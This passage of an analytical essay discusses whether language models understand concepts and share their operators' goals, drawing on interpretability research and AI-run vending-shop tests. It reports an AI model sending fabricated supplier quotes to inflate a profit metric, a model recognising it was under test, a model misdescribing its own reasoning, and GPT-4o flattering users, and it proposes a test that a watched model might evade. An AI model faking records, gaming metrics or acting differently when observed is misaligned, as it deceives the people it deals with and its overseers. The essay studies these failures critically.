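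*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could apply concepts they had defined correctly. It used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. The researchers then asked them to recognise, write and edit examples of the same concepts. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance, the failure rate was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for both writing and editing them. GPT-4o, for example, explained a rhyme scheme correctly and then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme.

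People can also fail to apply a concept they can define, as when a student who knows what a sonnet is writes a bad one. But a student who can define a rhyme correctly will rarely fail to recognise one, and exams rely on this when they treat a good definition as a sign of wider understanding. The results give a strong reason not to make the same inference about the seven models tested. These models are all older than those in the 2026 vending tests, and newer ones may apply concepts more reliably.

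Evidence on the other side comes from looking inside models. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The lists didn't show the board, but the researchers could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal numbers. When they altered those numbers to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reports that the internal numbers of Llama 2 models contain the approximate latitude and longitude of places named in their input. The alteration in the Othello experiment is especially valuable because finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it.

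Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made similar alterations in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. When the researchers replaced its internal pattern for Texas with one for California, the answer became Sacramento. The model was therefore combining two facts, not just repeating a memorised phrase.

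The same study gives a reason to distrust models' reports about themselves. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to do addition separately. A model's account of how it is pursuing an operator's goal could be wrong in the same way. The researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

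In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) draw on studies of this kind to argue that understanding comes in grades. A model has conceptual understanding when it links the different forms in which one thing appears. It understands the state of the world when it connects facts and tracks how they change, as the Othello model does. Principled understanding requires a compact internal procedure that explains many facts, so the model does not have to store each one. They add that a model may use cruder shortcuts alongside such a procedure.

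Claudius understood some parts of running a shop better than others. It knew what a discount was, and it could follow the argument that discounts for 99% of customers make no sense. It was much worse at keeping track of its own shop, and went back to offering discounts just after agreeing to stop. Its results improved in phase two, when it could see what each item had cost, which suggests that it had some grasp of how cost and price determine profit but often lacked the figures. The models that Vafa and colleagues tested had figures to work from but did not apply the principle behind them.

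### Knowing the score without sharing the purpose

A model that understands its instructions may still not share its operator's goal. In the vending simulation, the metric is the bank balance after one year. A real vending company would also need suppliers who trust it and customers who come back the next year. A false price history can raise the first year's balance, and the metric leaves out the losses that come later.

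In that respect the instruction resembles the hospital's cost label. But the cost model could not detect what its label left out. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about fraud, reputation and refunds, and can probably explain why an owner would object to a faked quote. Opus 5.5 sent the quotes anyway. Claudius, by contrast, treated people kindly but failed to raise the metric, even though it could state it.

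Models can also learn about the metric from sources the operator did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents under test seemed motivated mainly by learning how they were scored. Claude Fable 5.2 had read the paper that describes the vending simulation, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs. It recalled that the simulation gives each product a reference price, a base level of sales and a number for how strongly sales respond to price. The model took a supplier's closure for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It was partly right, since Andon Labs builds failing suppliers and refund demands into the test.

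This knowledge did not help it much. It placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and finished twelfth. Suspicion may have made it too cautious, but its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had also done poorly, averaging $5,422, so the low rank may have other causes.

An operator could test whether a model is pursuing the metric or the purpose behind it by giving the model a way to raise the metric without serving the purpose. Suppose the shop's accounting software wrongly adds $50 to the balance whenever the model prints a sales report. A model that pursued only the balance would keep printing reports, while one that shared the owner's purpose would tell her about the fault. The test could still mislead if the model recognised it as a test and reported the fault because it expected to be watched.

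OpenAI's update to GPT-4o shows that a model can also depart from its operator's purpose without planning to game a score. OpenAI had published a rule against flattery, which GPT-4o could presumably have explained, but training on users' approval still made the model tend to give more flattering responses.

### The four questions

OpenAI set GPT-4o's goal when it chose the reward signals and their weights, and users influenced the result through their ratings. In the shops, the goal came partly from Anthropic and Andon Labs, which instructed the model to make a profit, and partly from the model's earlier training, which had given it a tendency to please people. An operator who buys a model from another company also gets that model's tendencies, and may not learn of them before customers do.

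A language model's outputs quickly affect what it does next. A chatbot writes each reply from a conversation that includes its earlier replies, and an agent running a shop reads its own notes, its sales figures and its customers' complaints. Ratings of ChatGPT's replies also affect its behavior, but more slowly, by shaping later versions.

The models can adapt without retraining, but not reliably. Opus 5 matched a rival's price the day after its sales collapsed, while Claudius kept selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where it was free, even after a customer pointed this out. The flattering version of GPT-4o could change its tone within a conversation, but its general tendency to please did not change. OpenAI replaced it within about four days, so in that case the company, rather than the model, passed the causal test.

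Language models more plausibly represent what their goal is about than any other system discussed so far. To invent a believable price history, Opus 5.5 had to work out what a supplier would accept and could not check, and its written reasoning shows it calculating the figures. This is evidence that it has some grasp of how negotiation affects profit. But it doesn't show whether the model represents the owner's interest in still being trusted next year, because a model could have sent the same email whether it had no idea of that interest or disregarded it.
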